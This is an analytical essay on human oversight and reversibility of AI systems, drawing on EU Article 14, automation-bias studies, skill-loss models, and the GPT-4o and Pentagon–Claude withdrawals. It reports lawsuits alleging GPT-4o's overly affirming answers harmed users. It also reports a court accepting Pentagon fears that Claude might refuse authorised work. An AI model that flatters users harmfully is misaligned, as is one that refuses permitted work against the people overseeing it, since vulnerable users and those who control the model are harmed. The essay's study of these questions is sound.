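When people do need help, the kind of help matters. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared an AI adviser, a coach and a delegate in a negotiation. Participants as a whole gained most when the delegate negotiated for them, but when asked which they would prefer next time, 107 chose the adviser, 47 the delegate and 37 the coach. People gain less with an adviser, but they keep negotiating for themselves and are more likely to notice bad advice.

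Delegates also do not create leverage by themselves. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 20,000 people a year, and 2,000 of them appeal to a tribunal staffed by people, which costs the office £400 per appeal, or £800,000 in total. If delegates help 16,000 people to appeal, the total rises to £6.4 million, and the office has a good reason to fix its system. But if another AI system decides the appeals for 50p each, all 16,000 cost only £8,000, and the office can afford to let them continue indefinitely. Delegates put pressure on the office only when it has to spend a lot on its reply or obey somebody else's ruling.

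### Whether the advice changes

Collingridge already advised people to keep monitoring a technology's effects, and he knew that monitoring was expensive. A tool that can examine a million private conversations makes his advice easier to follow without changing it, because it makes monitoring far cheaper and finds harms that no ministry could have discovered by asking people.

Measuring who can settle a decision might lead an office to keep a human majority on its five-seat appeals panel. But the office would do this because it wanted to protect people's influence, and it could count the seats without any new technology.

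AI delegates are more likely than measures of human influence to change what is recommended. The Danish Board of Technology consulted fourteen people at a time because asking thousands to study every decision was impractical. If delegates represented people faithfully, a government could consult every claimant about every change to the rules. A technology assessor in 1980 would have had no reason to propose this, because it was impossible.

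Recommending AI delegates now would be premature, because agents still sound alike and their users rarely check them. The evidence supports a more modest role, in which AI advises claimants, interviews them afresh on each subject, drafts their appeals, and sends only what they approve. If governments later go further, they should give every claimant an agent as good as the office's own, since people with worse agents may never find out that theirs are worse. They should also make the office answer to a tribunal it does not control, because otherwise a ministry could consult 100,000 agents every week and ignore them all.

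## Keeping staff able to take over from AI

A tribunal that can overrule the benefits office may one day order it to stop using its AI claims system, but the order will achieve little if nobody at the office can still assess a claim. European law will soon require that people be able to stop certain AI systems, but it covers in much less detail who does the work afterwards.

### What Article 14 requires

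Under Article 14 of the AI Act, companies that supply a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice
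- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

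*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on how the law can keep human oversight effective, points out that having a person present does not satisfy Article 14 unless that person can override the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems in sensitive fields. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services among these fields in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). This group includes systems that decide who qualifies for public benefits, so a benefits office in an EU country would have to comply. The second group is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

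The Act originally applied these rules from August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second. After the 2026 amendments, *Article 113* sets the dates at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and systems already in use get a further grace period. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the changes to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

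The same law weakened a training duty that was already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with the right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest evidence. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.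 For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

The experiment compared good advice with bad advice, so these figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without advice. A commercial product would also probably be wrong less than 30% of the time. Rarer mistakes would harm fewer patients, but doctors would have fewer reminders to stay alert.

Other studies also found that wrong AI advice can mislead health professionals. Wang and colleagues, whom *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites, asked 40 clinicians to diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans, and attributed 45.5% of the mistakes the clinicians made with AI to automation bias. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. *The unintended negative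 consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors deferred to a large language model when it was wrong.

Doctors who use AI may still make fewer mistakes overall if the AI is usually right. But Article 14 relies on overseers when the AI is wrong, which is when its advice makes their own judgment worse.

The law expects overseers to interpret what the system produces, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving people explanations does not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes makes them trust a wrong recommendation more.

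Experience seems to help more. In a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced trainees were much less likely to be misled, though 20 people are too few to measure the effect well. But AI may keep new staff from gaining this experience. Today's senior radiologists learned by reading thousands of images unaided. A caseworker who joins the benefits office after it automates may never have assessed a claim alone, and would probably check the system's decisions about as well as the inexperienced radiologists did.

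The caseworker would also have less time. Someone who approves 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this overload "oversight saturation". Reviewers tire of repeated requests and start to approve by reflex, which can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is, and what the overseer can do about them. Training improves only the overseer's capability. If the screen shows a summary that leaves out a claimant's rare illness, even an expert will approve the refusal.

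Some remedies concern the job of overseeing AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it does not harm their careers when managers measure speed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that nobody who benefits from approving a system's output should oversee it, and recommends tracking whether people accept more recommendations as they get tired. A benefits office could do all of this within a few months, but it would need to let its caseworkers work more slowly.

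### A right to stop and nothing to go back to

If the overseers notice a serious fault and press the stop button, the software halts in a safe state. But claimants are still at risk if nobody can decide their claims, and managers who know this will be reluctant to let anyone press the button.

In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on AI and national control over technology, Tran (2026) separates the authority to change course from the practical means of doing so. Tran imagines two hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order the hospital to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. In the other, switching systems would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider evidence that the present one is harmful.

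Tran calls the authority "authoritative corrigibility" and the practical means "retained option value". They correspond roughly to the two numbers in the benefits office example. The first hospital has a high *h*, the chance each year that it decides to reverse, but reversing would be ruinously expensive. The second could reverse cheaply but has a low *h*. Tran therefore also covers the question of power that Collingridge left open.

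An organisation can easily appear to have a practical alternative when it does not. Tran regards a list of other suppliers, or a contractual right to leave, as weak evidence of one. Better evidence would be a move the organisation has tested, a funded plan, or staff who still have the expertise. Tran admits that maintaining these makes an organisation less efficient in the short term.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, applies a stricter test to financial firms. A fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control", and a human fallback counts only if it has enough staff, they can still work without the AI, and they practise often enough. If a firm has let its manual process deteriorate, Shelby calls the fallback fictional, even if the firm has documented it.

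One of Shelby's examples is a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions. The firm still has a call centre that could handle all of them, so it can tolerate losing the assistant. The danger is that managers will see few calls coming in and cut the call centre until it can no longer handle all the questions. In another example, a payments firm replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious transactions with an AI model and scraps the rules. If the model fails, the firm has nothing to run in its place.

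An AI model can also fail while still answering promptly. Its answers may get worse because its supplier has changed it or because it is handling a new kind of customer. A monitor that checks only whether the service is running will not detect this. Shelby therefore wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a model must become for them to treat it as having failed.

British financial regulators already require firms to decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and to show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. A similar EU law has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no such requirement, and neither set of financial rules covers a benefits office. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that until the high-risk rules apply in late 2027, contracts will largely determine whether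 staff could actually take over from AI.

The fallback also needs enough people. With the system, 100 caseworkers who each approve 300 recommendations a day get through 30,000 claims. If a careful caseworker can assess ten claims a day unaided, the same staff would manage 1,000. Maintaining normal service would take 30 times as many caseworkers, but the office could plan a reduced service. It might keep paying existing claimants at their current rate, have caseworkers assess the most urgent new claims, and make the rest wait. The plan should set a maximum wait, because that determines how many caseworkers the office needs.

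### A model of skill loss

Even a fully staffed fallback can fail if the staff forget how to do the job. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict when this will happen. Their model follows two quantities between 0 and 1: *H*, the level of human skill, and *D*, the share of work that people delegate to AI. A third number, *K*, is the AI's own ability, where 1 means as good as a human expert. Skill changes at the rate

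d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part is learning, which depends on the work people still do themselves (1 − *D*) and on the skill they already have, because people build on what they know. The small number ε, normally 0.01, represents what training could teach people who have lost all their skill. The last part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

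A separate equation describes delegation, which grows faster when the AI's advantage over people (*K* − *H*) is large and when everyone else is delegating too. This creates a loop in which people delegate because the AI is better, lose skill because they delegate, and so widen the AI's advantage.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with different values of *K*. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85, 0.16 at *K* = 0.90 and 0.05 at *K* = 0.95. They put the threshold at about *K* = 0.85 and call the result the enrichment paradox, because a better tool leaves people much less capable.

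Recovery is slow in the model because people with little skill learn slowly. If the office switches the AI off completely (*D* = 0), staff with no skill improve at a rate of 0.01α, while staff with half their skill improve about 25 times as fast. Forgetting is not slowed in this way. If learning and forgetting are equally fast (α = β), staff who delegate everything fall from full skill to 5% in a time of 3/β, then need about 5.7/α, nearly twice as long, to climb back to 95%. They will not start to recover unless somebody makes them practise, because they will go on delegating as long as the AI is available and better.

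Park and colleagues go much further and say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. The equation alone does not imply this, since recovery time depends on how α compares with β. They estimate both numbers from a single dataset on school mathematics, in which learning was about three times as fast as forgetting. At that ratio, recovery would be quicker than decline. But schools never stop teaching mathematics, so the estimate may not apply well to caseworkers whose trainers have all retired.

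The model's most practical result concerns practice. With *K* at 0.90, the simulated people kept the following levels of skill:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Skill kept (*H*) |
|---|---|
| No required practice | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

People who did 20% of their tasks without AI, or one day in five, kept 92% more skill than those with no required practice, but still less than a third of their skill. The paper's introduction, however, says that 20% practice preserves the majority. Park and colleagues treat 0.5 as the level needed for resilience, and only 40% practice reached it.

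Unreliable AI had a similar effect. At the same value of *K*, people whose AI was unavailable a quarter of the time kept 2.7 times as much skill as people whose AI never failed, because they had to do the work themselves whenever it failed.

### What the model rests on

The evidence that people lose skills they stop using is fairly good. Park and colleagues draw on four studies:

- Students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had not.
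- Nineteen experienced doctors detected growths in the bowel at a 21% lower rate without AI after 12 weeks of using it.
- People who relied more on satellite navigation lost more of their spatial memory over three years.
- In a simulator, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness after long use of autopilots.

The model takes its forgetting rates from these studies, but some of the studies support their rates better than others. For example, the model converts the pilots' result into a 38% loss of skill, although failing a test doesn't correspond to losing a fixed share of skill. Each rate also comes from a single measurement. A curve with one adjustable number can always be made to fit one point, so the fit is not evidence that the curve has the right shape.

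Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and it matched the scores closely with only three adjustable numbers. But they used internet adoption in place of AI, and scores may have fallen for other reasons, such as the pandemic or changes in what schools teach. They acknowledge that the fit cannot show what caused the decline.

The threshold and the near-permanent loss come from the equations, and nobody has observed either. Park and colleagues say the threshold should be treated as a hypothesis. The figures for practice come from the same simulation, so they are not a good reason for an office to choose 20%.

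Real AI is also hard to place on the scale. Park and colleagues estimate *K* by dividing a model's scores on four tests, including medical and law exams, by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later, and today's models are stronger. Doctors and lawyers have evidently not lost most of their skill since 2023, so exam scores may overstate how much of a job AI can do, or the decline may take many years.

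People might also use the time AI saves them to get better at something else. A caseworker who no longer checks forms could spend longer talking to claimants. In a version of the model with two skills, this made people slightly more capable overall, but only until AI became good at the second skill too.

In a study of the students, one group used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers, and its members did not do worse in the exam. If the same were true of caseworkers, the office could have them decide each claim before seeing the system's recommendation, which would be less disruptive than banning AI for a day. They would keep practising, and the system would still catch some of their mistakes.

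### When everyone saves by not checking

A careful person can decide to keep practising, but has less reason to if nobody else does. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by not cooperating but all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

Suppose two public offices rely on each other's records. If both check what their AI systems write, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one checks, it gets 1, while the other gets 4 because it saves staff time and still receives reliable records. If neither checks, errors spread through both sets of records and each gets 2. Each office gains by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

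Hila also explains how the habit spreads. The value of delegating is

*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

where *P* is the quality of the work, *C* the effort it takes, *n* the number of people who delegate, and *r* the advantage of working the way others do. Once enough people delegate, quality falls, because errors build up and fewer people can still recognise them. But each person's effort stays low. Suppose careful work has a quality of 95 and takes ten hours, or 9.5 an hour, while delegated work has a quality of 90 and takes two hours, or 45 an hour. The quality of delegated work would have to fall below 19 before anyone gained by going back to careful work, even without the advantage of doing what everyone else does.

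Hila calls the result delegation lock-in. Careful people start delegating to AI because they cannot keep up with those who already do, and each person who starts leaves one fewer who can check the rest. It is a kind of entrenchment in which people's ability to judge the technology has adapted to it.

The model is entirely theoretical, and dividing quality by effort makes careless work look better than it often is. The formula leaves out, for example, the compensation an office may have to pay for wrongly refusing a disabled person's claim. Hila also thinks that a minority of people who care about checking could prevent complete lock-in, and that audits, penalties and disclosure rules could make checking worthwhile for the others. In the two-office example, a fine of 2 for failing to check would be enough. If the other office was careful, an office that stopped checking would then get 2, compared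 with 3 for checking. If the other office was not careful, it would get 0, compared with 1 for checking.

### Storing a skill

Keeping staff able to take over from AI is a form of reversibility. Collingridge would have approved of it because it lowers the control cost, which he wanted people to consider before they committed to a technology. But his examples were mostly about equipment, and a skill is much harder to keep in reserve than a spare machine. An electricity company can store a spare generator, test it twice a year and start it when a power station fails, whereas a caseworker who has no claims to assess will gradually forget how to assess them. To preserve that skill, the office has to run part of the service without AI all the time, even when the AI works well.

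The earlier calculation assumed that an office automating in phases would keep caseworkers who could still do the job. Suppose instead that they have only approved recommendations for years, and that undoing a mistake takes three years and £60 million, as it would if the office had replaced them all. A mistake then leaves the office £78 million worse off over five years, compared with £6 million if the caseworkers could take over. Phasing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 77%, up from 32%. Managers who put the chance at 50% would do better to replace everyone than to keep paying caseworkers who cannot take over.

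Practice also makes it easier to discover mistakes. If the office picks a fifth of its claims at random and has caseworkers assess them without AI, it can compare their decisions with the AI's. A system that refuses 30% of claims when caseworkers refuse 20% of similar ones needs investigating, even if every dashboard shows it running normally. This would give the office the continuous monitoring that Collingridge recommended.

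The basic problem is about as old as Collingridge's books. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Park and colleagues cite, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to deal with the hardest situations while taking away the practice that would prepare them. The American aviation regulator already recommends that airline pilots fly manually more often when they are not busy. An AI researcher who recommends regular practice is therefore applying an established aviation remedy to office work.

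Practice does less to preserve human leverage. If 100 trained caseworkers spend their time rehearsing while the system decides nearly every claim, they can rescue the service in an emergency, but a strike by them would barely disrupt it. They could still testify that the system was making mistakes, which might raise *h* a little. Real bargaining power would take far more caseworkers, such as the 500 at which the earlier review stopped the cuts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation need not permanently disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Practice keeps an alternative available, but the people who want to use it may not have the right to make that decision.

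### Who pays for practice

Practising without AI reduces output most where AI is most useful. Park and colleagues estimate that staff would be about 20% less productive on days without AI. The loss would be far greater in the benefits office, where a caseworker who approves 300 recommendations a day with the system can assess only ten claims without it. One practice day a week would cut the caseworker's weekly total from 1,500 claims to 1,210, so the office would need about 24% more caseworkers to process the same number of claims.

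A private insurer that did this would have higher costs than a rival that did not, and customers would see no difference until something went wrong. The rival might reasonably expect a failure to affect the whole industry and the government to step in. Many firms are already moving toward the rival's approach. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, an April 2026 MIT report on more than 20 companies found that workers were supervising automated systems more and operating processes by hand less. The report found no consistent change in the skills their jobs required, so it is not evidence that workers had lost skills.

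Firms could share the cost by paying for a common reserve of trained staff. This would work if their systems failed at different times. But many firms rent their models from the same few suppliers, and Shelby warns that a fault in a widely used model would affect all of its users at once. The reserve would then be far too small for all the firms that needed it.

A legal requirement would deal better with domestic competition, since every insurer would have the same extra cost. Foreign rivals could still undercut them unless countries coordinated. Governments could also make suppliers help pay for their customers' fallback, which would at least leave suppliers with no reason to persuade customers that they did not need one.

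The benefits office has no competitors, so it can give staff practice at deciding claims without the system if ministers fund it. Ministers may be unwilling, because the money would go to caseworkers who seem unnecessary now that the system is in place, and the benefit might not be visible for years. Parliament could make it visible by requiring the office to switch the system off for one day every three months, without warning staff, and to publish how many claims they decided that day and how many of those decisions survived an appeal.

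## Two attempts to withdraw an AI model already in use

OpenAI and the American government have each tried to permanently withdraw an AI model that many people were using. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT, in August 2025, restored it within a week and removed it again six months later. In February 2026, the government ordered the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and the Pentagon took more than seven months to do so.

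### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to replace ChatGPT's older models. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogged about the launch, pointed out that OpenAI allowed no deprecation period, the time a software company normally gives customers to prepare for a withdrawal. Users lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and conversations they had started with GPT-4o continued with GPT-5. The new model reached more than 700 million people, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash*, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of them missed GPT-4o.

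Some users objected for practical reasons: they had built their workflows around GPT-4o and found its successor "dumber". Others were attached to it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human.

About a day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan. By 12 August all paying users had it again by default, and Altman pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reported. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, even though GPT-5 performed better in most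 ways.

OpenAI's decision to remove the model was therefore easy to correct. OpenAI learned of its mistake from complaints within hours, and it still had GPT-4o. But it restored the model only for paying users. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that subscribers had been cancelling. Free users may have missed GPT-4o just as much, but they had no subscription to cancel.

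### The second removal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas, and preferred its conversational style. By the time of the announcement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Fifteen days was arguably less than the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised, although users had known since August that the model might be withdrawn.

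*OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* estimates that about 800,000 people a day still used GPT-4o, a rough figure that assumes ChatGPT had 800 million users. That is 0.1% of all users, which understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since free users could not. If 5% of users paid, the share among those with a choice would be 2%. This was still a small minority, and OpenAI went ahead although TechRadar reported fresh anger. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o remained available to software developers, so OpenAI had withdrawn it from only one product.

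OpenAI may have had another reason for retiring GPT-4o. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The entry's AI-generated summary treats the lawsuits as a cause of the retirement. OpenAI did not give them as a reason, but a company defending itself in court would be unlikely to.

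If the allegations are true, the protests in August kept a harmful model in use for another six months, and the model may have harmed some of the protesters themselves. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that Claude users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably. But suddenly removing a model could also hurt someone who relied on it for comfort. The distress of people who lose a system is part of the control cost, and OpenAI could have reduced that distress in August by giving notice.

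### Why the government ordered the Pentagon to drop Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

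The Pentagon held that the law and the military, not a private company, should decide how to use its software. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, also worried about depending on Anthropic. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, whether the model had played a part. Anthropic called this a routine question. Michael recalled in Fortune (2026) that he wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a task during the next raid, and realised that the Pentagon had no alternative.

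On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

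The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months. Hegseth announced the designation and banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but required the company to keep supplying Claude during the changeover. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

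### Seven months to change models

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Officials at these agencies seem to have used Claude mostly as a separate tool that an administrator could switch off.

At the Pentagon, other software depended on Claude. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which military staff use to analyse intelligence and select targets. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) found that Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude. In mid-February, before the order, a senior official said that cutting ties with Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards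 dispute* (2026). Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran, and that on 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving work off the model.

Several things slowed the Pentagon's switch from Claude. According to Scientific American, engineers had to disconnect it from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified work. Staff who had spent months learning where Claude tended to go wrong also had to learn a new model's weaknesses. Removing Claude was harder at the Pentagon than at the Treasury, where it was easy, because the Pentagon had arranged much more of its work around the model. This fits Collingridge's account of entrenchment well.

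On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, including all of Maven "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now had ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Michael said they liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster. He had written the memo that justified dropping Anthropic, and the Pentagon has published no comparison of the models that would let outsiders check his account of them.

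By early October, about a month after the 180 days ran out, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The BBC's sources said the military had used Claude until then, including against Iran, according to 吳's (2026) Taiwanese account of the same report, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's description unless the military was using Claude in systems other than Maven. A former official told the BBC that such tools are not "plug and play" and that removing them is painful.

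The cost to the Pentagon is not public, and the Pentagon declined to discuss details of the transition with Scientific American. Other organisations also lost money. Trade associations told the California court that their members had lost contracts and had to re-engineer products that contained Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high figure, and the estimate covers the ban on contractors as well as the Pentagon's own change of model.

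### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

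The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war to spare one company a financial loss. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

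For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling covers the broader measures, such as the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to reconsider, and the case was still open in November.

Neither court required the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and her order of 26 March allowed it to switch to another.

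### Where the time went

Collingridge's factors help to show how the withdrawals differed.

| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Not public | Not public | 3 days from the ultimatum, after months of talks |
| Time to carry out | None, as each account changed over at once | 15 days from the announcement | Just over 7 months |
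| Cost | Cancelled subscriptions, number not public | Not public | Not public for the Pentagon; contractors lost contracts and rebuilt products |
| Who resisted | Users, and the paying ones won | Users, without success | Anthropic, with support from trade associations |
| What took over | GPT-5 | Newer OpenAI models | ChatGPT and Grok |

The Pentagon spent far longer carrying out its decision than making it. In the terms used earlier, *h* was very high because a president and a defence secretary could order a reversal within days. Like the first of Tran's two hospitals, the Pentagon had ample authority to change course but no quick way to do it.

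Michael said that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, because another company could overtake the Pentagon's supplier at any time. He therefore wanted several models. Collingridge also advised keeping options open, but he hoped people could do so without the expensive experience that led Michael to this conclusion.

OpenAI, by contrast, could remove GPT-4o immediately because it owned both the model and the product, but most of the inconvenience fell on its users. A withdrawal can look easy to the organisation that carries it out because other people have to adapt. A fair estimate of how hard this one was would include the hours users spent rebuilding their workflows, which nobody has counted.

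### Changing suppliers and returning work to people

In all three withdrawals, another AI model took over the work. People who had confided in GPT-4o got GPT-5, and military analysts who had used Claude got ChatGPT and Grok. In their public accounts of the Pentagon's transition, officials describe moving work between models and do not mention analysts doing the work themselves again.

As the Pentagon became less dependent on Anthropic, its dependence on AI if anything grew, with some staff relying on it more. One official told Vincent of instructing staff to run all their work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn how to use it. Another complained that four hours' work on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, because the government's version could not run agents or read email.

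The benefits office could easily end up in the same position. Suppose it pays £5 million a year for its claims system, and two rival suppliers offer equally good systems. Switching would cost £2 million and take seven months. If the current supplier tried to raise its price to £15 million, the office could switch, and the savings would cover the cost of switching in less than three months, so the supplier would probably not try. But returning the work to caseworkers would still take three years and cost £60 million, the same as when the office had only one supplier.

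A choice of suppliers helps with only some mistakes. If one company's model wrongly refuses people with a rare illness, a rival's model may assess them correctly. But changing suppliers won't help if the mistake was to let software decide claims at all, or if all the models have the same fault, which is likely when their developers train them on similar data. The day without the claims system proposed above would therefore test the office's fallback only if the office switched off every supplier's model at once.

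Easy switching also gives the office power over its suppliers, but it doesn't help anyone else hold the office to account. Claimants are no better able to get a refusal reversed because three companies are competing for the contract. They might even lose some protection. If a minister wanted to stop benefits for people who joined a protest, hundreds of caseworkers would have to carry out the order, and some of them might refuse or tell a newspaper. An AI supplier might refuse too, but the minister could then switch to another one.

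Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns, and that they would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. One company's refusal restrains a government much less than refusals by the government's own staff, because the government has to replace only a few contracts instead of thousands of people. But the Pentagon had reason to bargain while it had no substitute for Claude, and it was still exchanging draft contracts with Anthropic after announcing the ban. This dependence gave Anthropic some leverage, much as a benefits office's dependence on its caseworkers gives them leverage.

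That does not mean people should want suppliers to be hard to replace. The government had a serious argument. Nobody elected Anthropic, and voters cannot remove its managers if they dislike the uses it forbids. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance could later refuse something most citizens want. Congress could instead limit surveillance and autonomous weapons by law, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Citizens would then not have to rely on a company to refuse, but they would need a Congress willing to pass the law and courts willing to enforce it against the military.

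### Withdrawal for good or bad reasons

The Pentagon could have switched models much more easily if it had approved three interchangeable ones before February 2026. It could then have dropped Claude within days, whether because it had found a dangerous fault or because it wanted to punish a critic. Lin concluded that punishment was the motive, while the majority in Washington accepted the Pentagon's fears about security. Making withdrawal easier would not settle which of them was right. OpenAI could likewise use its control over its models to protect vulnerable users from a harmful one or to take away, without warning, one they relied on.

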